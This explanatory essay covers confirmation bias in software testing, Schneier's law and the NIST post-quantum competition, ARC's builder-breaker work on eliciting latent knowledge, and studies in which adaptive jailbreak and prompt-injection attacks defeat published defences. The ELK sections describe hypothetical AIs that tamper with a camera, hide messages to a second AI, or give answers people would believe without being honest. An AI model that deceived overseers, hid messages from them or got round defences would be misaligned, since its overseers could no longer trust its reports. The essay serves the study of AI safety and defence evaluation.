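In 1979 the computer scientist Glenford Myers told programmers to avoid testing their own programs, much as writers should avoid proofreading their own work. The revised edition of his textbook, *The Art of Software Testing* (Myers, 2004), keeps the rule. Programmers know what a program is supposed to do, so they may not notice when it does something else. They don't want to find errors in their own work, and they may fear what a boss or client will say. It is also hard to switch to trying to break a program after weeks of building it. Myers compares this to stripping wallpaper you hung yourself.

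Another of his reasons applies even to a programmer who is eager to find errors. Someone who misread the instructions for a program will probably base the tests on the same misreading, so the program will pass despite being wrong.

Myers also advises organisations not to test their own programs. Companies mostly judge a software project by whether it finishes on time and within budget, because those are easy to measure and reliability is not. Thorough testing puts both the schedule and the budget at risk, so it can count against a project manager even when it would benefit users.

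Myers accepts that programmers can find some of their own errors. He thinks the programmer who wrote the code is the best person to fix an error once somebody has found it, and he would even put a program's original designers on the team that tests the finished system. But he supports the rule with analogies rather than measurements. The rule also has obvious exceptions, and in the University of Auckland's *Myers' testing principles* (2015), a lecturer asks students to look for them. Good writers revise their drafts before showing them to anyone, and an outside tester may not know what the customer wants.

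### Testing that the program works

Myers opens his book by asking readers to write a set of tests for a program that reads the lengths of a triangle's three sides and reports whether all, two or none of them are equal. Readers then score their tests on a 14-point checklist, based mostly on errors that real versions of the program have contained. In his experience, highly qualified professionals score 7.8 on average. Few people try lengths of 1, 2 and 5, which can't form a triangle.

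Experimenters have found the same habit. In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) had people with varying expertise test software against a specification, a written description of what a program should do. The participants tended to test only what the specification mentioned. Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues (2005) review this research in *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* and report that testers run about four tests designed to show that a program works for every one that challenges it.

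Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, found the bias in every condition they tried, although it seemed weaker among more expert testers and when the specification was more complete. Some skilled computer scientists who had no specification made one up, but still mostly ran tests that they expected the program to pass.

A ratio of four to one can be reasonable if most users do ordinary things with a program, because a fault in its ordinary behaviour will then affect the most people. The ratio is more worrying for a safety scheme, because an attacker will deliberately try what the specification left out. In an experiment with programmers in industry, Causevic and colleagues also found that the neglected tests, those of behaviour outside the specification, were more likely to reveal a defect.

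A deadline might make the bias worse. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combined four experiments on this question. In the first, at the University of Oulu in Finland, 42 master's students designed tests for a music app from its specification. Half had 30 minutes and repeated reminders of the time, and the other half had an hour. The researchers counted how many tests checked something the specification stated and how many went beyond it. For example, if the specification says that a phone number field accepts digits, a test of whether the field also accepts a plus sign goes beyond it.

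The researchers eventually listed 18 possible tests within the specification and 50 outside it. Lecturers had encouraged the students to think of tests outside the specification. Even so, every student covered a larger share of the tests within it. The students with less time felt more rushed, but they were not significantly more biased and, if anything, were slightly less so.

The conclusion changed when Salman and colleagues analysed the first experiment together with the three later ones: time pressure significantly increased the bias. The results varied between sites, and the researchers could not explain why. Still, the combined result deserves more weight than the first one, because the first experiment had 21 people in each group and could easily have missed a modest effect.

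Six of the 21 Oulu students who had an hour stopped early, with between 6 and 15 tests each out of the 68 on the researchers' lists. They had little testing experience and probably ran out of ideas rather than time. Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) interviewed twelve professional testers for *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?* and found that experience pushed testers towards challenging a program, while time pressure pushed them towards confirming that it worked.

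None of this research shows that programmers test their own programs worse than other people would. The Oulu students had not built the music app, and the twelve professionals worked in dedicated testing teams. The bias affects people who have no stake in the program, so having someone else test it won't necessarily remove the bias.

### How a good score can end a search

Programmers often judge their tests by branch coverage. A branch is one of the routes a program can take at a decision point, and branch coverage is the percentage of branches followed at least once during the tests. Suppose an online shop gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more and charges £5 on the rest. The program has two branches, so a test with a £60 order and another with a £20 order give 100% coverage.

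Suppose the programmer wrote "more than £50" by mistake. Both tests still pass and coverage is still 100%, but a customer who spends exactly £50 pays for delivery. Coverage also can't reveal a branch that the programmer forgot to write, such as one that rejects an order for a negative amount. Myers points out that tests can miss both kinds of error even if they follow every possible path through a program, a much stricter standard that is usually impossible to meet.

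The computer scientist Stephen Edwards and a colleague measured how misleading the score can be. They used 101 programs from a university course in which each student had written a queue, a simple structure for storing data, in two different ways. The students also wrote tests and were graded partly on branch coverage. On average, their tests covered 95.4% of the branches in their own programs. The researchers then estimated how many faults there were in all 101 programs and found that each student's tests could detect an average of 13.6% of them.

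The original abstract gives 13.6% as the average share of the faults found by one student's tests. Later accounts sometimes make this result sound even worse. *How do students test software units?* (2021) says that all the students' tests combined found only 13.6% of the faults. The whole class together may have found more than that, but perhaps not many more, since 90% of the students had written very similar tests. Most of them checked the happy path, meaning ordinary use in which nothing goes wrong.

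Most of the faults were in other students' programs, so the figure does not mean that students missed 86% of the faults in their own. A student had no reason to write a test for a mistake that only a classmate would make. The experiment does show that tests can score 95% for coverage and still be poor at finding faults in programs that do the same job. A student who stopped at 95% because the score looked good would have badly overestimated how thoroughly they had searched for faults.

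Larger comparisons also suggest that coverage is a weak guide to how well tests detect errors. *Automated Assessment of Student-written Tests Based on Defect-detection Capability* reports on nearly two million test runs against more than 36,500 real student errors, and found no strong correlation between coverage and error detection. The best predictor was how well a student's tests did against programs written by other students. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021) summarises research by Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes, who found that most of the apparent benefit of high coverage came from having more tests. The correlation was only low to moderate after they controlled for the number of tests.

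An earlier experiment with student programs supports Myers's point about misread instructions. Students whose programs were correct wrote tests that exposed 87% of the flawed programs in the class, compared with 63% for students whose programs were wrong. A student who misunderstood the assignment might well have made the same mistake in the program and the tests. But weaker programmers may also be weaker testers, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

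### How programmers decide that they are done

Aniche, Treude and Zaidman (2021), in *How Developers Engineer Test Cases*, asked 13 software developers with an average of about ten years of experience to record themselves thinking aloud while they tested a short piece of code. The developers hadn't written the code, which came from a public library.

Six of them used a coverage report to see how close they were to finishing. Many also looked back over the code or their tests near the end, but most only skimmed. One glanced through the code, saw nothing else to test and declared himself ready. Only three went back to the documentation and checked systematically for anything they had not tested. Checking the documentation is the most useful of these methods for finding a feature the programmer forgot, because that feature won't appear in the code or a coverage report. In a separate survey of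 72 developers, 47% said they frequently or always used their own experience to judge whether they had tested enough.

At least seven of the 13 developers reached 100% branch coverage. The researchers also made small artificial changes to the code, a technique called mutation testing, and measured what share of them each developer's tests detected. Those seven developers' tests detected between 84% and 92%. Some of the undetected changes may have made no difference to what the code did, in which case no test could have caught them. Several developers who tested the same function scored exactly 88%, so either the remaining changes were of this kind or the developers all overlooked the same ones.

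The developers also had trouble recognising a wrong answer. Seven of them were unsure at some point what the code should do, ran it, and accepted the result without checking the documentation. One saw his test fail and concluded, "Oh, this is what the method should return." A test that takes its expected result from the code's own output will pass whether or not the code is right. Myers recommends writing down the expected result before running a test, because otherwise people tend to see a plausible answer as a correct one. His advice would have helped here only if the developers had taken the expected result from the documentation.

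According to Myers, software teams usually stop testing when the scheduled time runs out or when every test passes. He calls both rules useless. A team can satisfy the first by doing nothing until the deadline, and it can satisfy the second sooner by writing easier tests. The second rule is particularly tempting for a team that wants to finish, because people tend to choose tests they expect the program to pass even when they don't mean to cheat.

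### When other teams attack the program

In a series of contests called Build It, Break It, Fix It, programmers wrote software knowing that other people would attack it. Teams had about two weeks to build a program that met a specification and kept data secure. They then received the other teams' code and won points for breaking it. Finally, they could fix the faults that others had found in their own code.

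Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, spent six months analysing 94 programs from four of these contests. They counted 182 distinct vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use). Other teams had submitted 866 successful or attempted exploits against the programs, often several for the same flaw. The researchers found 42 vulnerabilities that those teams had missed.

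The builders in *Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests* (Votipka, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) had almost nine years of programming experience on average, and many had just finished a 24-week series of courses that covered secure programming. Yet 78% of the programs contained a vulnerability that came from misunderstanding security, while 21% contained one from a simple programming slip. In 45% of programs, the team had not tried to meet a less obvious security requirement.

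For example, one task was to write a secure log for an art gallery's alarm system. Several teams encrypted data so that nobody could read it, but did nothing to stop an attacker from altering it. A builder who thinks encryption is enough will test whether an outsider can read the log, find that they can't, and stop testing.

Misunderstandings were harder for the other teams to exploit too. They exploited 97% of the simple slips but only 71% of the misunderstandings. Some misunderstandings needed a complicated attack, and some attackers may have misunderstood security the same way the builders did. An outsider helps find this kind of flaw only if they know something the builder doesn't.

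The contests don't show how well the builders searched their own programs. Votipka and colleagues saw only the code teams submitted, so their count left out any vulnerability a team had already found and fixed. The builders also had good reason to spend their time on other things, because speed and extra features earned points straight away, while security affected the score only if another team found a flaw.

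Some teams ignored flaws even after others had pointed them out. Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2020), in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, report that in three contests, repairs dealt with only 23%, 38% and 45% of the valid bug reports. Teams could win back points by showing that several reports described the same fault, but many repaired nothing. Parker and colleagues suspect that some had no hope of winning and that others had already scored enough to pass their course. Offering prizes to lower-placed teams in the third contest made no clear difference. Overconfidence can't explain why teams left flaws they knew about. They more likely left them because nobody was going to use the programs and they had little to lose.

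### Does it help to have built one?

The contests also produced evidence in favour of insiders. Parker and colleagues found that attacking teams that had built a working program themselves found about four more security flaws than teams that had not, after allowing for the size of the team and the contest. This makes sense, because someone who has solved a problem knows where it is difficult. The researchers found no clear benefit from specialised bug-finding tools, perhaps because those tools look for common errors such as crashes, and most of the flaws in the contests came from faulty design.

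The estimated advantage is four flaws, but the statistical range runs from almost zero to about eight. The advantage could also reflect general ability. Of the 141 attacking teams, 115 had built a working program, and 18 of the other 26 had tried and failed, so those 18 may just have been weaker programmers. The successful builders were also attacking other people's programs, so the result shows that knowing the problem helps, but not that having written the program under test does.

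This is a problem for the simplest version of Myers's rule. If a company gives its testing to people who have never built anything similar, it may remove the author's bias but also lose the knowledge that makes testers effective. The ideal tester would have built a similar program but have no stake in this one.

### The same people on both sides

*Understanding the how and the why*, by Fulton, Votipka and colleagues, came closest to comparing how the same people search their own code and other people's. The researchers followed 14 teams of undergraduates through a three-week course based on the contest. Each team spent a week building a smart home controller with rules about who could use which device. The researchers recorded changes as the teams worked, so they could see flaws that a team introduced and later removed.

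The teams introduced 147 vulnerabilities while building and removed almost half of them, partly with the help of tests from the instructors. Of the 80 that remained at the end of the week, the other teams missed only 19.

It is tempting to conclude that outsiders were better at finding flaws, but there were many more of them. If n teams search independently and each has a chance d of finding a given flaw, then:

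chance that at least one team finds it = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If 13 teams each have only a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one does is about 75%. That is close to what happened, so each outside team could have been much worse at searching than the builders. But the outsiders had the harder job, because the builders had already removed the flaws they could see.

Several teams did not test their own programs thoroughly while building them, but then wrote a thorough set of tests to attack everyone else's, so they clearly had the skill. Fulton and colleagues think these teams probably ran out of time during the first week, though the rules may have mattered too, since teams earned points for finding flaws in other teams' programs.

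The teams rarely discovered their own misunderstandings, and usually corrected one only after an instructor's test or another team's attack exposed it. Teams that wrote detailed designs tended to leave out fewer security features and make fewer slips, but they also tended to stick with the design even when it contained a misunderstanding. Once somebody explained the mistake, most teams fixed it, and some used what they had learned to attack other programs.

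These students both built and attacked programs, but they attacked after building, so they had more experience by then. The rewards and the time available also differed. A fairer experiment would give each programmer the same time and the same reward per flaw for searching their own program and a stranger's, then compare how many of each program's flaws its author found with how many a single stranger found. Neither the contests nor the classroom studies did this. Their results give good reason to distrust a designer's claim to have tested enough, but they can't show how much of the problem comes from being the author.

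## What becomes of ciphers and alignment proposals that their authors could not break?

Running a cipher does not show whether it will keep a secret, so cryptographers judge it largely by whether anyone can find a way to break it. Researchers who propose ways to align future AI have a similar problem, because some of the failures they worry about might appear only in systems more capable than today's.

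### Schneier's law

In 1864 the English mathematician Charles Babbage remarked that everyone who knows a little codebreaking is convinced they can build a cipher nobody else can read. The historian David Kahn made much the same complaint in *The Codebreakers*. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that anyone "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break" (Schneier, 1998), and the writer Cory Doctorow named this Schneier's law in 2004. Schneier later quoted Babbage and Kahn alongside his own version in *Schneier's Law*.

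Babbage and Kahn described overconfidence, whereas Schneier's point is that people who build a cipher and fail to break it treat that failure as a sign that the cipher is strong. An author will usually fail to break their own cipher whether or not it is sound, so the failure is weak evidence. If an amateur would find an existing flaw only one time in twenty, someone who started at even odds that the cipher was flawed should still put the chance of a flaw at 49% after the amateur finds nothing.

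An author who keeps fixing the flaws they find will eventually have a design they can't break, so "I can't break it" is true of almost every cipher published in good faith. Authors differ in how good they are at breaking ciphers, so Schneier asks designers what else they have broken. His own team, whose members all had experience breaking other designs, spent more than 1,000 hours attacking its cipher Twofish. He thought the analysis, not the design, made Twofish strong.

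A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, on a cipher he invented at college in the early 1970s. He thought even government agencies couldn't crack it. Years later he found the same cipher in introductory textbooks, as a simple homework exercise in codebreaking.

Paying an expert to review a design doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999), a client with no training in cryptography insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke it in a day. The client fixed it, and the firm broke the second version in two days and then broke the third. The fourth version survived the 40 hours of analysis that the contract paid for, and the client was satisfied.

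Schneier argues that this client was in a way worse off than before, because any remaining flaw was now harder to spot and the client had a written report in the cipher's favour. The fourth version was presumably stronger than the first. But after three broken versions in a row, there was good reason to expect that the fourth could be broken too, and the search for flaws had ended only because the money ran out.

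### How many ciphers fail?

Stories like these are a poor guide to how often designers are wrong, because people retell the breaks and seldom write about ciphers that held up. On the other hand, many flawed ciphers may never face a serious attack, so nobody counts them as failures. In 1998 Schneier was seeing about two new amateur ciphers a week, and he wrote that experts only examined designs that were interesting or likely to give them something to publish.

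A public competition reduces both problems because it has a complete list of entrants. In 2017 NIST, the US standards agency, posted 69 submissions for cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, checked what had happened to each by November 2023. He called a submission broken only if someone had publicly shown that its smallest version was easier to break than AES-128, a widely used standard cipher. He counted doubtful cases as unbroken.

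| Group | Submissions | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Still unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Of those 48, chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Of those 48, dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 (10%) |

Bernstein helped design some of the surviving submissions and is a sharp critic of NIST, but he gives the evidence for every break, so others can check his count. For 20 of the 33 broken submissions, attackers demonstrated the attack, in some cases within a minute. For the other 13, they estimated how much work it would take. A few of those attacks would still take far more computation than anyone could carry out, so "broken" sometimes means only that a design fell short of the required standard.

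Attackers broke some submissions almost immediately, reporting breaks of at least four before the end of 2017. Just six people helped break 22 of the 33 submissions on Bernstein's list. They included Bernstein himself and Ray Perlner, who worked on the competition at NIST. Publishing a design therefore helps most if it attracts a few very skilled people with a reason to attack it.

Authors sometimes find the flaw themselves. Philippe Gaborit helped design four of the submissions that survived the first round, and he was one of the eight people who developed the attack that broke all four.

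The 48% doesn't show whether designers of ciphers stop looking too early, because the list leaves out every design that an author broke and threw away, and nobody knows how many there were. If 90% of first drafts are flawed and every unbroken submission is sound, authors must have caught about 90% of the flawed drafts to end up with a list on which 48% are flawed. If only half of first drafts are flawed, they caught about 8%. The competition does show that an author's failure to break a design is not enough to rely on.

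Oddly, the designs NIST chose also did worse than the ones it dropped. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would have produced a result this bad less than 1% of the time. However, his calculation treats the breaks as independent, and he points out that they weren't. The ten broken designs NIST chose fell to only six lines of attack.

One of his possible explanations is that NIST cared more about speed than security, and that faster designs are riskier. Another is that attackers concentrated on the designs NIST had picked. If so, some of the 18 dropped designs that remain unbroken may look safe only because people stopped attacking them.

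### A design that held for years

SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, survived three rounds of NIST's evaluation. An early comment on it gave reasons to think that its designers had underestimated the computing resources an attack would need, which would have made it safer than they claimed. In 2022 NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke one version of it in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Maino and Martindale independently found a fast attack.

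SIKE's years of survival were some evidence that it was secure. Across the competition, the known failure rate fell from 48% to 25% among schemes that got through the first round. But nobody had found the right way to attack SIKE in those years, and once two groups did, its record was no longer evidence of security. The competition still served its purpose, because NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard.

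Outside review can also miss flaws in systems that people already depend on. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased AI models had led each company's researchers, working independently, to flaws in some of the cryptography on which internet security relies. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were present long before anyone noticed them. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which came out of the competition that Bernstein studied.

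The companies add that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That is a good rule, but survival justifies trust only against the kinds of attacker who have tried. A long record of survival is less reassuring once a more capable kind of attacker appears, such as a new AI model. The companies haven't named the algorithms or published their methods, so the public can't tell how much review the algorithms had received or why that review failed.

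In 1999 Schneier advised companies to use algorithms that many experts had studied for years, because no firm could pay for that much analysis. Doing so still looks better than inventing a cipher, since attackers' new tools would presumably work on home-made ciphers too. But when everybody relies on the same few algorithms, a flaw that all the reviewers missed does far more damage.

### Playing both sides

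Alignment researchers have tried to copy the cryptographers' habit of attacking every design. Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes his approach in *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021). He thinks of a way to train an AI so that it won't deceive people or resist correction, then tries to think of a plausible story in which that method fails, and alternates between the two.

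*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the testing of alignment proposals as a game between a builder and a breaker. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible action and picks the action whose results look best to people. It could get a good-looking result by tampering with the camera so that the diamond still appears after a thief has taken it. The builder must find a way to make the AI report what it knows about the diamond, whatever the camera shows.

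The builder first proposes training the AI on simple cases, where people are sure of the right answer, and hoping that it will also answer honestly in harder ones. The breaker replies that the AI might instead learn to give the answer a person watching the video would believe. Both behaviors would score perfectly in training, because people believe the truth in the simple cases. They differ only when the video fools people, which is when an honest answer matters most. The builder must now find a method that rules out the second behavior, and the breaker then attacks that method.

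The breaker only has to show that a failure is possible, even if it is unlikely, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the AI thinks. Christiano also finds this approach faster, because it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to predict how it would behave in practice.

Christiano aims for a method to which nobody can find a counterexample despite trying hard. This is the situation Schneier warned about, and it is worse when one person both proposes the method and looks for counterexamples. Christiano doesn't treat such a method as proven. He would build and test it, and he accepts that experiments could still reveal failures nobody had imagined.

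One person can make progress this way. Christiano's post gives failure stories for three approaches, including iterated amplification, his own plan for using AI assistants to help people supervise more capable AI. But a designer can think of an objection without taking it seriously. In a comment, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah noted that people had raised a similar objection to iterated amplification early on. Christiano replied that he had probably always been able to tell a story about how it might fail. Even so, until mid-2017 he had thought that something like it might work without too many big changes.

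### A prize for surviving the first attack

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder by submitting proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which ARC would try to break. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal won at least $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had already described, even if ARC could break it with a new one. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

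The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC sorted about 90% of the proposals into families and described at least one counterexample or serious objection for each family.

The proposals were surprisingly similar. Of the 29 credits in ARC's list of winners, 16 are for one basic idea, rewarding the AI for answers that a second AI finds useful. ARC had already considered most of the approaches itself. That could mean its own search had been thorough, but the entrants had started from the examples and problem description in ARC's report, so they may also have shared ARC's blind spots.

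ARC's counterexample to the most popular idea was that the first AI could hide messages to the second in its choice of words, which would let it be useful without being honest. Some entrants blocked this by restricting the wording or checking that the answers were consistent with one another. ARC replied that the AI could hide the messages in made-up details that nobody could check, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC wasn't sure that an AI could do this efficiently in realistic cases, and it awarded prizes to these entrants partly because they had forced it to make such a pessimistic assumption.

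Other entrants wanted to penalise the AI for drawing on too much of its own knowledge when answering. They hoped that working out what a person would believe would take more information than reporting the truth, but ARC replied that it might sometimes take less.

Many of ARC's counterexamples depend on a similar assumption, that imitating a person's beliefs can be much simpler or faster for an AI than translating what it knows into honest answers. If that were false for real systems, many of the counterexamples would fail together, much as one attack broke all four submissions that Gaborit helped design.

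### Can anyone check the break?

When a cryptographer demonstrates an attack on a cipher, others can run it to see whether it works. False claims still happen, but they can be corrected. According to Bernstein, NIST once announced an attack on a submission called pqNTRUSign, then admitted that it had no concrete attack.

A story about how a future AI might fail is much harder to check. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more optimistic about handing alignment research to AI where experiments or formal methods can check the results, and calls the rest conceptual. Much of the builder-breaker game is conceptual in this sense. ARC judged the contest entries on paper, so its results can't provide a failure rate like the one for ciphers. ARC also judged whether its own counterexamples worked, and it admits to making many fuzzy judgement calls.

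A breaker can at least check whether a story contradicts itself. Christiano once rejected the simplest version of a method because an AI might learn to simulate the world in atomic detail. He then realised this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But he came up with a less extreme version of the story, decided it could probably happen, and returned to looking for a better method. He may well have been right, but it is hard to prove a breaker wrong when he can always adjust the story.

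Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is convincing enough for him to go back to looking for a new method. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until something shows that it isn't, which he called "a pretty low bar". A low bar makes sense if trusting a bad method would be catastrophic and rejecting a good one would delay the work by a few months.

The risk of rejecting a sound method rises with the number of stories the breaker considers about how it could fail. Suppose each story has an independent 10% chance of wrongly persuading the breaker. After 20 stories, the chance that the breaker has rejected the method is 88%. A hard-working breaker with low standards would therefore reject nearly everything, and the results would be of little help in comparing methods. Companies will keep training AI whether or not any method survives, so they need to know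 which of the imperfect ones to use.

Bias in alignment research can therefore work for or against a proposal. A builder who wants a method to work may accept it because they cannot think of an objection, while a breaker who expects every method to fail may accept a weak objection. When one person does both jobs, the outcome could depend on which job they are better at or enjoy more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* suggests asking for more than a failed search for attacks. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and blocks them one by one, while someone with a security mindset looks for a reason to believe the system is safe and tries to make that reason depend on as few assumptions as possible. For example, ordinary paranoia leads people to guard a password file against thieves. A better design stores the passwords in a scrambled form that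 is hard to reverse, so its safety depends less on preventing theft.

A commenter on Christiano's post drew the same contrast and asked where his method fitted. Christiano saw the security mindset as a further step. After failing for a while to think of a way the method could go wrong, a researcher can try to write down why no such failure is possible. Critics can then question each assumption, even if they can't think of a complete failure story.

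Cryptographers have long written arguments of this kind, called security proofs. A proof typically shows that breaking the system would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Bernstein cites one author who considers these proofs the only reasonable basis for a design, and another who lists many "provably secure" systems that failed. Neither compared the failure rates of systems with and without proofs, so their work does not show how much safer a proof makes a design.

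## How often do defences for AI models fail once others test them?

Researchers publish defences for AI models much as cryptographers publish ciphers, and a few specialists regularly try to break these defences. Some defences protect against adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model err, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Others protect against jailbreaks. More recent ones protect AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending email, against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a message in the user's inbox, and the agent follows those instructions instead of the user's.

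A static test tries a fixed list of attacks, usually ones that worked on earlier models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and tailors the attack to it. A defence can pass a static test because its designers built it with those attacks in mind, but a real attacker can try others.

### Image defences in 2018 and 2020

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The nine included every defence there that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, except two that came with mathematical proofs. The team broke six completely and one partly.

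They could not refute the more modest claims made for the other two models, which still classified 47% and 15% of images correctly under attack. The weaker model's designers had claimed only 16%, because they had already attacked it properly themselves.

All seven broken defences disrupted a measurement that attack programs usually rely on. These programs measure how small changes to an image affect the model's answer, and use the result to choose the next change. Without a reliable measurement, they failed to find images that could fool the model, though such images still existed. The designers saw their own attacks fail and wrongly concluded that their defences worked.

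Some designers had good reason to keep testing their defences. One team reported that its model stayed 80% accurate against an attacker who knew everything about it, but the team's own results showed 67% accuracy against an attacker who knew less. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so the better-informed attack must have been a poor one. Another team dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind and cut the model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

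Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test by 2020, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and got past all of them. Most of the defences added no protection. The team sent its results to the defences' authors, and everyone who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

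The 2020 result is better evidence of premature stopping than the 2018 result. In 2018 the attackers had to develop some new techniques, so a defence's designers might not have known how to find the flaw. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The designers knew they should attack their own work and had started to, but they stopped when an attack failed, without finding out whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

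One team's results should have made it suspect that its own attack was too weak. Its model was 63% accurate against an attack that ignored the defence and still about 57% accurate against the team's tailored attack, which should normally have lowered accuracy much further. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 44%, almost the same as without the defence.

Other failures are harder to blame on designers stopping too early. One team "seemed to have done everything right", and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected its defence to survive. They eventually noticed that the team's attack had been aiming at slightly the wrong target, and correcting this cut one version's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

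### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences for language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. They had generally used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose attack programs that they ran with little computing power and did not adjust to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adjusted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

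Some of the defences gave the model extra instructions, some trained it on known attacks, some filtered what it read, and some relied on a secret check that the attacker supposedly didn't know about. One model trained to resist prompt injection had let through 2% of attacks on a static test, but it let through 96% of the adaptive attacks. Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop harmful answers, failed every time.

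Nasr and colleagues also tested several prompt injection defences with static and adaptive attacks on the same benchmark. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against four of them. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters. MELON runs each task again without the user's request to check whether the agent still takes the same actions.

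| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, so a useless defence tested on that model with that attack would have got a perfect score. PIGuard reduced the success of adaptive attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

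The team also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges was beaten by at least one contestant. On the 29 tasks that both the contestants and the team's main attack program attempted, the contestants collectively succeeded at all 29 and the program at 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of them could try each task while the program had a single run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded at 75%.

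Most individual attempts to beat the defences failed. In one challenge, the defence MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. A defence that a determined attacker can always beat may still be useful for stopping most casual ones.

### Results that point the other way

Google's researchers tested defences for their own model more thoroughly than most authors do. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried three attack programs on eight defences for Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 combinations, an adaptive attack, tailored to the defence, did at least as well as one prepared against an undefended model. In the other eight it did worse, and the researchers suspect that the defence misled the attack program with its feedback but was still vulnerable. Adaptive attacks can therefore also give false reassurance,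 so a careful author would run both kinds.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection. A set of 1,799 prompts that had worked 92% of the time on the older model worked 18% of the time on the new one. But when Shi and colleagues ran new attacks against the new model, they reached 94.6% success in one scenario. They write that without those attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

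They also got better results by following the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information, which lowered the attack's success rate in that scenario to 6.2%. The warning could get in the way when a user does want to share private information. It might also fail against a stronger attack, since Nasr and colleagues beat a fairly similar defence 95% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

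Later replications also find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, but they differ on the size of the gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the best attack's success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones on one small model. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues, whose attacks got past each of the eight defences they tested more than half the time.

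The defences that held up best in 2026 did not rely on the model's judgement. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to get secrets out of nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code checked each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This was a fairly easy task, though, because the filter only had to stop the model from revealing particular secrets.

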